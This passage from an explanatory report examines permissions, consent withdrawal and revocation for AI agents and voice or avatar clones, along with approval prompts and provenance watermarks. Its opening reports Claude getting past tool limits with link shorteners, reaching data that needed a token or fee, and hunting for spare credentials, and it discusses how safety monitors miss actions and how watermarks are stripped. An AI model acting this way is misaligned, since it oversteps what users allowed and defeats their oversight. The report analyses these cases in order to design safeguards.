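Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes more serious failures on real systems. In some cases Claude submitted a sensitive form on a website when it should not have. In others it worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

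The link-shortening cases are the most useful for designing limits, because the limit was in the tool and the model still got past it. A tool that checks the address it receives may not recognise a forbidden site behind a shortened link. Similarly, an airline agent could get around a limit on each payment by splitting a €500 booking into two payments of €250. Moving a limit from the instructions into software is an improvement, but the software has to check the result of the agent's actions, such as the site it reaches or the total it spends.

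Spare credentials can also defeat a limit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that met a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching the computer's settings for other access tokens. If the traveller's agent has a capped mandate but can also read an email containing his full card number, it could use that number to spend more than the cap allows.

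*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded to the October cases by removing live web access from its internal evaluations. Anthropic trains Claude and so can shape its behaviour more directly than any customer can, yet it still chose to remove the access. The provider of an AI travel agent can't do the same, because the agent would be useless without the web, but it can withhold credentials that the task doesn't need.

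### Why people click "allow"

Asking a person before each action may be less safe than it sounds. NIST warns that people who get too many requests stop thinking about them, which South calls consent fatigue.

Better evidence came in August 2026, when Anthropic changed how Claude Code, its programming agent, asks for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of the prompts. The approval rate alone proves little, since most of the commands were probably safe. But about half of active command-line users had also written standing rules to let some commands run without a prompt, which suggests that many of them found the prompts a nuisance.

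Anthropic then paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Each worked on a coding task and answered permission prompts. Partway through, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

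An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the check had missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%.

There are reasons to be careful with these results. The testers had nothing to lose in the test environment, and people may read more closely when the files or money are their own. Anthropic also had a product to promote. It found that serious, unrequested harm was more common in manually approved sessions (6.3%) than in automatic ones (2.4%), but those figures come from sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, and people who chose automatic mode may have been doing different work. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss, because all the testers worked in the same artificial setting.

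### Sending only the risky requests to a person

Suppose an agent asks its user for approval 60 times a day and each request takes 20 seconds to read, for a total of 20 minutes a day. If software sends only the riskiest 5% to the user and lets the rest through, the user reads three requests in one minute.

South describes a way of doing this without making the user sit at a screen. Software scores the risk of each action and allows the routine ones. For an unusual action, the agent asks the company that issues its tokens for permission. That company sends a description of the action to the user's phone, and the user can approve or refuse the action when convenient while the agent gets on with other work. The underlying standard is Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication.

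Whether the arrangement is safe depends on two numbers. Let *s* be the share of dangerous actions that the software sends to the user, and *c* the share of those that the user refuses. The share of dangerous actions stopped is then

*s* × *c*

If the software flags 89% of dangerous actions, the rate at which Anthropic's check blocked them, and the user refuses 17% of those, as the testers did early in their sessions, together they stop about 15% of dangerous actions. That is barely more than the 13.6% that testers stopped when they saw every prompt. If the user reads three requests a day carefully enough to refuse half of the dangerous ones, the share stopped rises to about 45%. Saving 19 minutes makes the user safer only if they spend some of that time reading the three remaining requests.

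This is a reason for the software to refuse some actions outright, as Anthropic's check does. When the check blocks a command, Anthropic says, Claude usually finds a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

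The 57 requests the user never sees each day matter more than the three he sees. An agent that makes 60 requests a day makes 21,900 a year. If one in a thousand is seriously harmful, about 22 a year are. Software that misses 11% of these would let through two or three, and software that misses 81% would let through about 18.

Both of those miss rates come from tests of the same product. The 11% is from the experiment with paid testers. Anthropic reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 81% comes from an outside stress test of 128 scenarios, summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The test gave Claude tasks that varied in risk and in how much a mistake could affect, then counted the actions that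 exceeded Claude's permission. The figure is high partly because Claude Code lets some actions through without checking them, including edits to files within the project. The check still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions that it should have examined.

The stress test used an older model and deliberately difficult cases, so its 81% miss rate is not a forecast for ordinary work. But the gap between 11% and 81% means that a provider has to test its own software on the kind of work its agent does, rather than rely on a miss rate measured on someone else's. Any action the software lets through without review should also be easy to correct. An agent could choose an aisle seat without review, for example, but it shouldn't transfer someone's pension that way, however high the software's confidence score.

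The software also has to determine what the user permitted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as permitted. For example, one user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. General instructions such as "handle my travel" can lead to the same error.

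An agent shouldn't be able to influence its own risk score either. Anthropic's check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might bias its decision towards approval, or the web pages the agent reads, which might contain hidden instructions. This makes sense for computer commands, which mostly contain the information needed to judge them. A flight booking often lacks that information, so a similar check for travel would need the refund terms from a source that neither the agent nor a stranger could alter, such as the airline's signed order.

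Another approach is to predict what the user would decide. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a user study of what influences people's decisions about an agent's data access, and used the results to build an assistant that predicts future decisions. This could work well for preferences, such as whether a hotel may know the traveller's phone number. It would be unreliable for judging danger if it learned from tired users. A model that perfectly predicted the decisions of Anthropic's testers would have approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

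### What suits an agent and what doesn't

Text filters such as Live Moderation are poorly suited to checking what AI agents do. They look for material that is objectionable in most settings, but the harm an agent does usually depends on the setting. A €900 payment with the reference "December rent" is fine if it goes to the landlord but harmful if it goes to a fraudster who has sent the tenant new bank details. The two payment requests could be identical except for the account number. Checking whether the action matches the user's request is more useful, and requires some facts about the recipient.

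Filters are still useful for the few things that an agent should almost never do, whatever the context. Anthropic designed Claude Code's check never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that must turn off the automatic mode or run the command themselves. An AI travel agent could have a similar rule against sending passport scans to any site that isn't on an approved list.

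Project approval carries over to AI agents much better, at least for rare and expensive acts. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to run a single command, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Plans may be wrong more often or leave more room for differences of taste, but people are evidently willing to say no when they can see the whole job. A traveller could approve a complete itinerary once, with the flights, hotel and total cost on one screen, instead of answering a dozen prompts about searches and seat maps.

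An approval process as slow as the marketplace's would not work for most purchases. Waiting a few days is reasonable when an agent proposes to sign a lease or sell a car, but a cheap fare may be gone by the evening. An agent can, however, give the person more information to decide with than the marketplace can. Michael Caine has to decide from a proposal because no audio exists yet, whereas an agent can find the flight first and show the traveller the exact fare and refund terms.

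## Withdrawing permission

A narrator who regrets sharing her voice might only want to keep new customers from using it. Or she might want every trace of the clone gone, including an audiobook already on sale. Withdrawal can do up to five separate things:

- stop new grants, so that nobody else can start using the voice
- stop new output by customers who already have it
- delete the clone
- delete the recordings used to make it
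- recall finished output

ElevenLabs, OpenAI, Microsoft, HeyGen and Synthesia each offer some of these controls, but often only the customer can use them, and the person whose voice or face was copied has to ask.

### Who can switch off a clone

In ElevenLabs' Voice Library the narrator has direct control, because people may share only their own voices, from their own accounts. She turns off a switch and the voice disappears from the library. She can then delete the clone, but if she agreed to give customers notice, she has to wait until the notice period ends, according to ElevenLabs' *How do I delete a voice I've shared with the Voice Library?*

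If a publisher made the clone through OpenAI, the publisher controls it, and OpenAI's guide gives the narrator no way to delete the clone or her consent recording herself. *Delete voice consent* describes a command for deleting the recording, which requires the customer's secret key. Deleting the recording should stop the publisher from making more voices with it, but OpenAI doesn't say there what happens to voices already made. Those have to be deleted or revoked separately. OpenAI says a request to use one can then fail with a "not found" error.

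Microsoft's *Endpoints* describes a single command that customers can use to suspend a custom voice. Microsoft says that this takes effect almost immediately and that the customer can reverse it. Customers can also delete the training recordings, but Microsoft may keep its own copy of the voice model and the recorded consent statement for as long as necessary to protect the security of its service. There is a case for keeping the consent recording, which could help settle a complaint, but it is harder to explain to the narrator why Microsoft would keep a working copy of her voice.

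An older version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech* gave more control to people who clone their own voices in another company's app. The company had to let them remove their voice at any time, through a reasonable and straightforward process.

HeyGen's customers can delete an avatar made from video, according to the company's *Video Avatars API*. In its *Biometric Information Privacy Notice* (2024, last updated May 2026), HeyGen promises people in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland that it will destroy the face measurements behind the avatar within 60 days of the avatar's deletion.

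Diaz-Gomes explains in *What happens when an avatar or voice is retired?* that Synthesia retires a stock avatar when the actor behind it withdraws consent. Customers can make new videos until the retirement date and keep the ones they have. If they later want to correct an old video, they have to choose another avatar. To avoid this problem, Diaz-Gomes recommends that customers make a custom avatar, because they control how long it stays available. This is sensible advice for an employer, but if the avatar shows an employee, the employer controls her likeness.

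A customer can also ask Synthesia to delete an avatar, voice or video. Synthesia removes all copies from its systems within 90 days and confirms this in writing, according to Diaz-Gomes, in *What is the time frame to complete a deletion request?*

| | New grants | New output by existing customers | The clone | Source recordings | Finished output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs (Voice Library) | Stop at once | Stops at once or after the notice period | Owner can delete it after any notice period | Owner can request deletion where the law gives that right | Stays usable |
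| OpenAI | Customer can delete the consent recording | Stops once the voice is deleted or revoked | Can be deleted | Customer can delete the consent recording | No recall described |
| Microsoft | Left to the customer | Customer can suspend the voice | Microsoft may keep a copy | Customer can delete training data, but Microsoft may keep the consent recording | No recall described |
| HeyGen | Each new video avatar needs a new consent video | Stops once the avatar is deleted | Customer can delete it | Face measurements go within 60 days in the EEA, UK and Switzerland | No recall described |
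| Synthesia | Stop when a stock avatar retires | Stops when a stock avatar retires | Deleted within 90 days of a request | Probably covered by the same 90 days | Stays usable |

OpenAI's Sora app came closest to a recall. People could see every video that included their likeness, even other users' drafts, and could delete any of them, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). Deleting a video in the app did not remove copies already downloaded.

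Other avatar makers promise less. Deleting the recordings behind a Google avatar removes the selfie and voice data and prevents new content, but published videos stay up, according to Google's *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps*. Vyond, which makes business videos, emails the owner of a shared avatar when a colleague uses it and lets the owner watch the result, according to Vyond's *Consent and Sharing Permissions for Custom AI Avatars*. The email doesn't remove a bad video, but it lets the owner know whom to complain to.

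### ElevenLabs' notice periods

A publisher halfway through an audiobook would be in trouble if its narrator's voice disappeared overnight. ElevenLabs therefore lets her promise a notice period, during which customers who already saved her voice can go on using it. If she doesn't set one, they all lose access as soon as she stops sharing. If she does, it must last between three months and two years, according to ElevenLabs' *What is a notice period?*

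The company's contract, the Voice Library Addendum, illustrates the rule with a notice period of 30 days, which is shorter than the minimum on the help page. A sample in ElevenLabs' developer documentation also shows a notice period of 30. The examples may be left over from an earlier rule, or somebody may just have picked a convenient number. A narrator who wants a 30-day period will have to see whether ElevenLabs offers her one when she shares her voice.

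Suppose a speaker has promised 90 days' notice and stops sharing her voice on 1 March. New customers can't add the voice from that day, but a publisher that already saved it can use it until 30 May. The publisher can keep using anything it generates by then.

ElevenLabs says the period gives customers time to move to another voice, but the Addendum doesn't restrict them to finishing work they have already begun. The publisher could use those 90 days to finish a half-completed audiobook, but it could also generate audiobooks of the next three novels in the series for later release, even though the speaker has asked to withdraw the voice.

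A longer notice period may earn the narrator a higher rate. ElevenLabs also lets customers filter the library by minimum notice period, so a company planning a long project can skip voices that could be withdrawn at short notice. A narrator who wants to be able to leave immediately may earn less and get fewer customers. She can lengthen her notice period later but never shorten it, so a short one is safer if she isn't sure.

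ElevenLabs' *Introducing Voice Actor Payouts* describes the arrangement as "full control" for the voice owner. She does choose freely at the start. But if she chose the longest period when she needed the money, she may no longer see it as full control two years into a successful career.

The notice period doesn't bind ElevenLabs. Under the Addendum, it can remove any shared voice at any time without notice, so a customer who filters for two years' notice is protected only against withdrawal by the narrator. Illinois residents can't share voices, so a narrator who moves there must tell ElevenLabs and remove her voice. The Addendum doesn't specify whether existing customers still get their notice period in that case.

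ElevenLabs gives customers good warning before it shuts off a voice. It notifies them by email and in the app, and their software can look up the exact shut-off time in the `disable_at_unix` field, described in ElevenLabs' *Get voice*. Customers can also set up webhooks, which are automatic messages from one company's server to another's. According to ElevenLabs' *Webhooks*, the removal notice includes the shut-off time and suggests up to three similar voices. If the narrator changes her mind, ElevenLabs sends another message cancelling the notice.

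ElevenLabs sends no further message when the period ends, so the customer's software has to store the date. ElevenLabs lists automatic retries only for messages about phone calls, so a customer whose server was down on 1 March might miss the removal notice. The customer could still learn of the removal from the email or the date field.

### Changing the limits later

Sometimes a narrator wants to stay in the library but under stricter rules. She might turn on Live Moderation after hearing her voice in an advert she hates. But ElevenLabs applies a new setting only to later customers, so the company that made the advert can continue as before.

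To put existing customers under the new rule, she would have to stop sharing the voice, wait out her notice period and then share it again. Sharing it too early resets the period. ElevenLabs has a reason to protect existing customers, since moderation can slow down a phone system and block scripts that used to work. As a result, though, she can immediately restrict only new customers, not the existing ones whose behaviour made her want the rule.

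An airline has no comparable reason to hold a traveller to an old limit. If he lowers his agent's budget from €300 to €200, the airline hasn't done any work that relied on the extra €100, so the new limit should apply immediately to every purchase that hasn't been completed.

Signing a permission with a lower limit may not cancel the old one in the software. If a traveller signs a permission for €300 and later signs another for €200, the first stays unchanged, and the agent may now have both. Similarly, an OAuth server can issue a new access token with a narrower scope, but the old token keeps its wider scope until it expires or the server cancels it. Lowering a limit therefore requires cancelling the old permission as well as issuing a new one, while raising it only requires a new permission.

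### Data protection consent and paid licences

A two-year notice period looks hard to reconcile with European privacy law. Article 7(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving consent. Whatever a company lawfully did before the withdrawal remains lawful, so the article doesn't require it to recall audiobooks released before then.

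But Article 7(3) helps the narrator only if the company relies on her consent. The GDPR gives companies other legal grounds for using personal data, including the need to perform a contract with the person. HeyGen relies on explicit consent to compare a customer's face with the footage, and on its contract with the customer to create the avatar.

HeyGen deletes the data from the comparison within minutes, so the right to withdraw consent at any time applies to a check that has usually finished before anyone could change their mind. The legal ground for the avatar, which may last for years, is the contract, though the person can still end the service and delete the avatar. An employee whose company ordered the avatar may have no contract with HeyGen. The contract ground covers only agreements with the person whose data is used, so her employer would need another legal ground for using her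 face.

ElevenLabs' position is less clear. Under its *Privacy Policy*, updated on 24 November 2026, the company relies on contract or legitimate interests to provide its services, and also relies on consent when it checks that a voice belongs to the user. However, the Voice Library Addendum makes consent to the processing of voice data a condition of sharing a voice, and states that nothing in it limits anyone's privacy rights. A narrator in Germany with a two-year notice period could argue that she had consented to the clone and could withdraw that consent immediately. ElevenLabs could answer that the clone is based on her contract, and a regulator or court would have to decide.

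Withdrawal may also come too late for training data. When a European user objects to HeyGen training its AI models on their footage, HeyGen stops and deletes identifiable data within 60 days, as far as it can without damaging models it has already trained. HeyGen considers data irreversibly absorbed into a model to be no longer personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, was more cautious. Its Opinion 28/2024 requires a case-by-case assessment of whether a trained model is anonymous.

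A paid licence is usually harder to withdraw than consent because both sides have given something up for it. Britain's Health Research Authority asks people for permission to use their photographs and lets them withdraw it at any time, after which it won't put the image in new publications (Health Research Authority's *Photography and video consent form*). The Authority loses little by agreeing to this, but a publisher that has paid a narrator £5,000 and announced a release date could lose a lot if she withdrew. If she breaks a promise to license her voice for five years, the publisher may be able to claim compensation.

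A notice period for withdrawing permission can benefit narrators too. Few publishers would pay much for a voice that could be withdrawn the day before release, so narrators can charge more if they can make a binding promise. But people with little money are the most likely to sell a long commitment, and they may not foresee how much the clone will later compete with them. That is a good reason to cap notice periods, but not to let every licensor leave without notice.

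### Suspending consent during a strike

SAG-AFTRA's 2025 video game contract has an unusual clause that lets performers suspend consent to new material made with their replicas during a strike. The union had just been on strike against the large game companies for nearly 11 months. Without the clause, a studio could use a striking actor's replica to produce the lines she was refusing to record.

The suspension is temporary and applies even if the studio hasn't misused the replica. It stops only new material, so the studio can still sell a finished game. This limit suits a strike, which puts pressure on an employer by withholding work, because existing recordings don't replace the work being withheld.

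Microsoft's suspend command could carry out such a pause in moments, and the customer can restart the voice afterwards. But only the studio would have access to the command, so a performer on strike would still rely on her employer to use it, and on her union to enforce the contract if the employer refused.

### Cancelling an agent's tokens

A traveller who wants to stop his agent has to make its credentials stop working. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009), a 2013 standard, provides a command for this. The agent's software sends a token to the server that issued it, and the server cancels the token. If the software sends a refresh token, the server should also cancel the access tokens that came from the same approval, if it can cancel access tokens.

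The standard expects the software that holds the token to send the command to cancel it. This works when the traveller deletes his account with an honest agent company, which can then cancel the token. It is less useful when the agent is misbehaving, because he would be relying on it to cancel its own access. He needs a button that works without the agent's help, for example on the airline's account page. The narrator also needs a way to cancel access to her clone herself, because her publisher holds the only key.

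The airline may keep accepting a token after the server cancels it. Many access tokens contain an expiry time and the server's signature, so the airline can check them without contacting the server. This is fast and works even if the server is down, but the airline doesn't learn about the cancellation.

One remedy is for the airline to check with the server that the token is still valid before every purchase. Another is to make tokens expire so quickly that cancelling them hardly matters. An agent working continuously would need to replace a ten-minute token 144 times a day, which is a manageable load for most servers, and a refresh token lets the agent do this without disturbing the traveller.

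The server can also notify the airline of the cancellation. The Shared Signals Framework, which the OpenID Foundation finalised in 2025, defines how companies send each other signed messages about security events, such as the end of a user's session. The airline would subscribe to messages from the traveller's sign-in company. When he cancels, the airline gets a message, matches it to his account and refuses the agent's next request.

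The airline has to subscribe before anything goes wrong and program its systems to act on the messages it receives. That is realistic for an airline and a large sign-in company. A small hotel that the agent found this morning probably won't have subscribed, so a short expiry time is better protection there.

### How long a cancelled agent can keep acting

If a service checks only the expiry time, the longest exposure after cancellation is easy to work out. Let *L* be the token's lifetime and *u* the time since the server issued it. When the traveller cancels, *L* − *u* of its life remains. The agent could start an action at the last moment, so add *D*, the longest time an action takes to finish:

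longest exposure = (*L* − *u*) + *D*

Suppose the server issues a ten-minute token at 2:00 and the traveller cancels at 2:03. The token is still valid until 2:10. If the agent starts a two-minute booking just before then, the booking finishes at about 2:12, nine minutes after he cancelled. The longest delay is the token's lifetime plus the booking time (*L* + *D*), or 12 minutes, which happens if he cancels just after the server issues the token. If he is equally likely to cancel at any point in the token's life, it will have five minutes left on average when he does.

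The formula holds only if the server stops issuing tokens after he cancels. If somebody forgets to cancel the refresh token, the agent can keep getting new access tokens, and the exposure could last for months.

| What ends the permission | Longest time in which new use can begin |
|---|---|
| The service asks the issuing server before every action | Almost none |
| The server sends the service a message | The delivery time, or the token's remaining life if the message gets lost |
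| A ten-minute token expires | 10 minutes |
| A payment mandate expires after an hour, as in AP2's examples | 1 hour |
| A 90-day notice period for a cloned voice ends | 90 days |

The ten-minute and ninety-day delays have different causes. The token worked for its last ten minutes because the airline didn't check whether it had been cancelled, and the system's engineers would happily remove this delay. ElevenLabs could switch off a voice immediately, as it does when there is no notice period, but the ninety-day delay exists because it has promised customers that it won't.

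An agent that makes a €50 purchase every ten seconds would still spend €3,000 in ten minutes. For agents that spend money, a firm budget may therefore limit the damage more than a shorter-lived token would.

A mandate that lets an agent watch fares until Friday is a bigger risk because it lasts longer. If the traveller cancels on Tuesday and the companies handling his card check only the expiry date, the mandate keeps working for three more days. Long mandates like this need a way to cancel them that takes effect immediately.

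### Purchases and tasks already under way

If the traveller cancels the agent, the ticket it bought yesterday remains valid, just as finished audio from a cloned voice stays usable after the narrator withdraws her permission. The traveller has an advantage over the narrator if the ticket is refundable, because the refund terms give him an agreed way to undo the purchase. Otherwise, he is left with a ticket he may not want.

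Subscriptions are easier to miss. If the agent signed him up for an airport parking plan at €15 a month, the parking company will keep charging his card after the agent has lost all its access. When he cancels the agent, the agent company should show him a list of the continuing commitments the agent has made, so that he can end the ones he doesn't want.

Stopping an agent immediately can also leave a task half done. Suppose the agent has bought a flight to Lisbon and is holding a hotel room until midnight. If it loses access now, the traveller may arrive with nowhere to sleep. Interrupting a payment is even riskier, because stopping between the charge and the ticket could leave him with neither his money nor a seat. The airline should finish or reverse a step like that before it shuts the agent out.

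For the rest of the trip, the agent company could replace the agent's permission with a much narrower one. The agent could then release the hotel room, collect receipts and report what remains undone, but couldn't buy anything. If the traveller wants the hotel after all, he can approve that one booking.

A compromised agent shouldn't keep even the permission to release bookings. If the traveller cancels because somebody has hijacked his agent, it might use that permission to cancel his whole holiday. The agent company's staff or the traveller would have to clean up. A cancellation screen could have one option for a traveller who is finished with the agent and another for one who thinks something is wrong, with the second shutting off all access.

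### An airline that hasn't heard

Under section 3.10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an agent's actual authority ends once the agent has notice that the principal wants it to stop. Under section 3.11, however, its apparent authority continues for as long as a third party, such as an airline, can reasonably believe that the agent is still authorised.

Suppose the traveller has connected his agent to his airline account. On Monday he tells the agent company to stop, but a bug leaves the refresh token working, and on Tuesday the agent buys a €250 ticket. The agent has no actual authority to buy it, but the airline has his earlier approval on file and hasn't been told of any change. The airline could therefore argue that he still owes the fare, leaving him to recover the €250 from the agent company.

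If he had disconnected the agent on the airline's website on Monday, the airline would have had a weak case. A Shared Signals message that reached the airline's computers would probably weaken its case too, even if its booking software didn't process the message. The outcome is less clear if the airline never subscribed, or if it accepted year-old tokens without checking that they were still valid. A court might well decide that a company that ignores an easy check can't claim it reasonably believed the agent still had permission.

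The rule puts the risk on the traveller because he chose the agent and is usually better placed to tell the airline that the agent no longer acts for him. This can seem unfair to someone who has clearly said no, but without the rule a shop would have to contact the customer before every order in case he had dismissed his agent, which would defeat the purpose of having one.

Lingering authority and a notice period both let somebody rely on a permission after its owner has withdrawn it. Lingering authority protects the airline only while it reasonably doesn't know about the withdrawal. Under a notice period, a publisher can keep using a narrator's cloned voice for up to two years after learning by email that she wants to leave.

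### Notice periods for agents

The warnings that come with a notice period would work well for agents. ElevenLabs' removal notice gives an exact end time and some replacements. A similar message to an airline could state when the agent's authority ends and whom to contact about existing bookings. It would also help to give the agent time to finish a payment or release a hotel room, as long as it can't make new purchases.

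Letting the agent carry on against the traveller's wishes is much harder to justify. A publisher may need the narrator's particular voice to finish a book, but an airline doesn't need a particular agent to keep buying tickets. The agent could also run up new debts for the traveller while it kept running, which a voice clone can't do to the narrator. And the traveller might be cancelling because the agent has been spending his money badly.

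Agency law is similar. Under section 3.10, a principal can normally end an agent's actual authority even after promising not to. The principal may owe compensation for breaking the promise, but the agent still has to stop. The main exception is a power given as security, such as a lender's power to sell a borrower's shares if the loan goes unpaid. The power protects the lender, so it would be worthless if the borrower could cancel it. Few AI agents that book travel or shop for people will hold such a power.

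Businesses sometimes need a long handover. A company replacing the agent that orders its office supplies might want the old one to run for 30 more days while the new one learns the job. It can set an end date 30 days away and bring the date forward if the old agent starts ordering the wrong paper. A supplier that needs 30 days' warning before the orders stop can ask for that in its own contract with the company. The company could then meet that obligation by placing the orders itself.

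## Records, labels and traces

Suppose a speaker who has promised 90 days' notice stops sharing her voice on 1 March, then hears it in a new audiobook in July. The publisher can keep selling the book if it generated the audio by 30 May, when the notice period ended, but it had no permission to generate the audio after that. Three kinds of evidence could help settle this, and a traveller in a dispute with an airline needs similar evidence.

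| Evidence | What it can show | For the speaker | For the traveller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent record | Who agreed, to what, and until when | Her recorded statement and her notice period | His permission, with its €299.99 limit |
| Usage log | Who used the permission, and when | The publisher generated chapter three on 2 June | The agent bought a ticket at 14:05 |
| Mark on the output | Where a file or message came from | A signal in the audio that identifies the platform | A signature on the order |

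The speaker could learn from a mark which company's software made the audiobook, but she would need the log to find out when it was made and the consent record to know whether that date matters.

### What platforms keep

To document consent for a cloned voice, Speechify keeps the recording of the speaker reading its consent phrase. It no longer asks for an email address, so it may be able to prove that a speaker agreed but have no way to contact them.

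OpenAI keeps a more basic record. A customer who uploads a consent recording gets back an entry with an identifier, a creation time, a language and a name, according to OpenAI's *Create voice consent*. The name is a label the customer chooses, so it could be "spring campaign" instead of the speaker's name. The entry has no field for a purpose or an end date. A publisher with 40 narrators would have to keep its own list of which entry belongs to which contract.

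Besides these records of permission, a company may keep records of use. ElevenLabs claims that it can instantly trace all audio from its models to "the user responsible for the generation". If that works on an edited clip, ElevenLabs could identify the account used to make the July audiobook, though the account may be in a false name.

### Who can see the log

A platform can use its log to ban a customer, help the police or defend itself in court. The speaker benefits only if the platform shows her the log or acts on it for her. ElevenLabs promises to review and act on all known infringements, but somebody has to notice an infringement first. The speaker might guess from a jump in her earnings that someone is using her voice heavily, but not what they are using it for.

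Before it closed, Sora let people see every video made with their likeness. Vyond shows an avatar's owner each video and which colleague made it. Vyond's approach is easy to accept because people can share an avatar only within one company's subscription, but it would cause trouble between strangers. A publisher using a clone of a narrator's voice won't want her to read an unreleased novel by an author she has never met. If her clone answers the phone for a plumbing firm, a full log would give her the callers' names and addresses, possibly from thousands of calls.

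A summary would avoid most of this. The platform could show her each customer's name, the dates of use, the amount of speech and a broad category such as "audiobook" or "telephone", and let an independent reviewer hear particular clips if she complained. She could have answered her question about the July audiobook from the dates alone.

### Signed metadata

If the speaker doesn't know which platform made a recording, she doesn't know whose log to ask about. A mark that travels with the file can tell her. The main standard for this is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. It works roughly like this:

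1. The software that makes the file writes statements about it, for example that an AI model generated the audio.
2. It computes a hash of the audio and adds it to the statements.
3. It signs all this with its maker's private key. The signed package is called a manifest and usually sits inside the file.
4. Anyone who receives the file can use free software to check the signature and recompute the hash. If someone has changed the audio or the statements, the check fails.

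C2PA's *Content Credentials* bases trust on the signer's identity. A manifest can also carry a trusted time-stamp, which lets people check the signature years later. A time-stamp of 2 June on the audiobook file would give the speaker strong evidence against the publisher.

The manifest is easy to lose, however. The Decoder found that Sora's download button kept the manifest, but that right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a video without it. OpenAI said that all Sora videos carried the manifest. A LessWrong user who tested this reported finding it only in videos downloaded without a visible watermark (*OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*). Social media platforms also remove the manifest. The Washington Post uploaded an AI video to eight of them in 2025, and all eight stripped it, according to the article's text in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube added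 a warning, inside the video's description.

Things had improved somewhat by March 2026, when a reporter posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos for Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Part of the problem is that platforms look for different things. Instagram recognised some images from Meta's own AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed, because Meta records the information in a field that they apparently don't read, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*. (IPTC sets technical standards for the news media.)

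Cloned voices may be harder to label than fully AI-generated videos. YouTube adds its disclosure when valid Content Credentials indicate that AI made the entire video. Real footage with a cloned voice-over might not qualify, although the uploader can still declare it.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern too faint for people to notice. It is part of the sound itself, so it remains when someone strips the metadata. Developers usually train two neural networks together. One makes tiny changes to the audio, and the other learns to detect them after the audio has been compressed or filtered. Some watermarks carry a string of bits that can identify the model that made the speech, while others only show that the audio is watermarked.

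*Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) tested two well-known watermarks, AudioSeal and WavMark, and a new one on 1,000 speech recordings. The table shows the percentage of watermarked recordings each detector caught when set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked ones.

| Treatment of the recording | AudioSeal | WavMark | Juvela's watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 96.8 |
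| MP3 at 64 kbps | 100 | 100 | 96.9 |
| Simulated room echo | 81.7 | 100 | 25.4 |
| Mimi, a neural codec | 1.3 | 0.21 | 83.6 |
| NanoCodec, another neural codec | 0.9 | 0.42 | 77.2 |
| Three neural codecs in a row | 1.8 | 0.11 | 21.9 |

A neural codec compresses speech into a very short code, then uses a neural network to rebuild the sound. The rebuilt speech sounds much like the original, but the watermark's faint pattern may be gone. Random guessing would catch 1% of recordings at this setting. AudioSeal caught 1.3% after the Mimi codec, so the watermark had effectively disappeared.

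Neural codecs are often free and run on modest computers. They also have legitimate uses, such as sending speech over a slow connection, so someone could remove a watermark without meaning to.

Juvela's watermark did better because its training included Mimi and a second codec, SNAC. It also held up fairly well against NanoCodec, which was not used in training. However, its detector missed the watermark in about 3% of unaltered recordings and did badly with echo. *CRAW* (2026) describes another watermark designed to survive neural codecs and reports better results against them than earlier methods. A determined person can still run a recording through several codecs to try to remove the watermark, though this reduces sound quality somewhat.

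If a broadcaster checked 10,000 genuine recordings at the setting in the table, about 100 would falsely appear to have a watermark. That error rate is low enough for deciding which clips to investigate, but too high for accusing a publisher. A match with the platform's log would be much stronger evidence.

Watermarks could also help when a publisher trains a second clone on finished audio from the first, which hosting can't prevent. Resemble AI says its watermark persists through training, so people can trace a new model's output back to the watermarked audio it learned from (Ahmed (2024), in *Written Testimony of Zohaib Ahmed, CEO and Founder of Resemble AI*). This is the company's own account, and it predates many of today's cloning systems.

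### A genuine mark on an unauthorised clone

Metadata and watermarks show where something came from, but not whether the person in it agreed. If a scammer falsely ticks a consent box and clones someone's voice, the platform will mark the resulting audio the same way it marks everyone else's, and the mark will correctly identify where the audio came from.

People in the industry sometimes treat watermarks as evidence of consent. Ahmed told US senators that watermarks would let voters "distinguish between voices created with consent and unauthorized deepfakes". Resemble AI required a consent recording before it would make a clone, so its watermark was indirect evidence that someone had passed the check. But Consumer Reports' researchers got past that check a year later. A missing watermark also proves little, since the recording could be genuine or its watermark could have been lost.

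A manifest could be more useful if it contained a random identifier for the permission, which only the platform could match to its consent record. The speaker could then send the July audiobook to the platform and ask whether that permission was valid when the publisher generated the file. The file would not contain her name or contract.

### What EU law now requires

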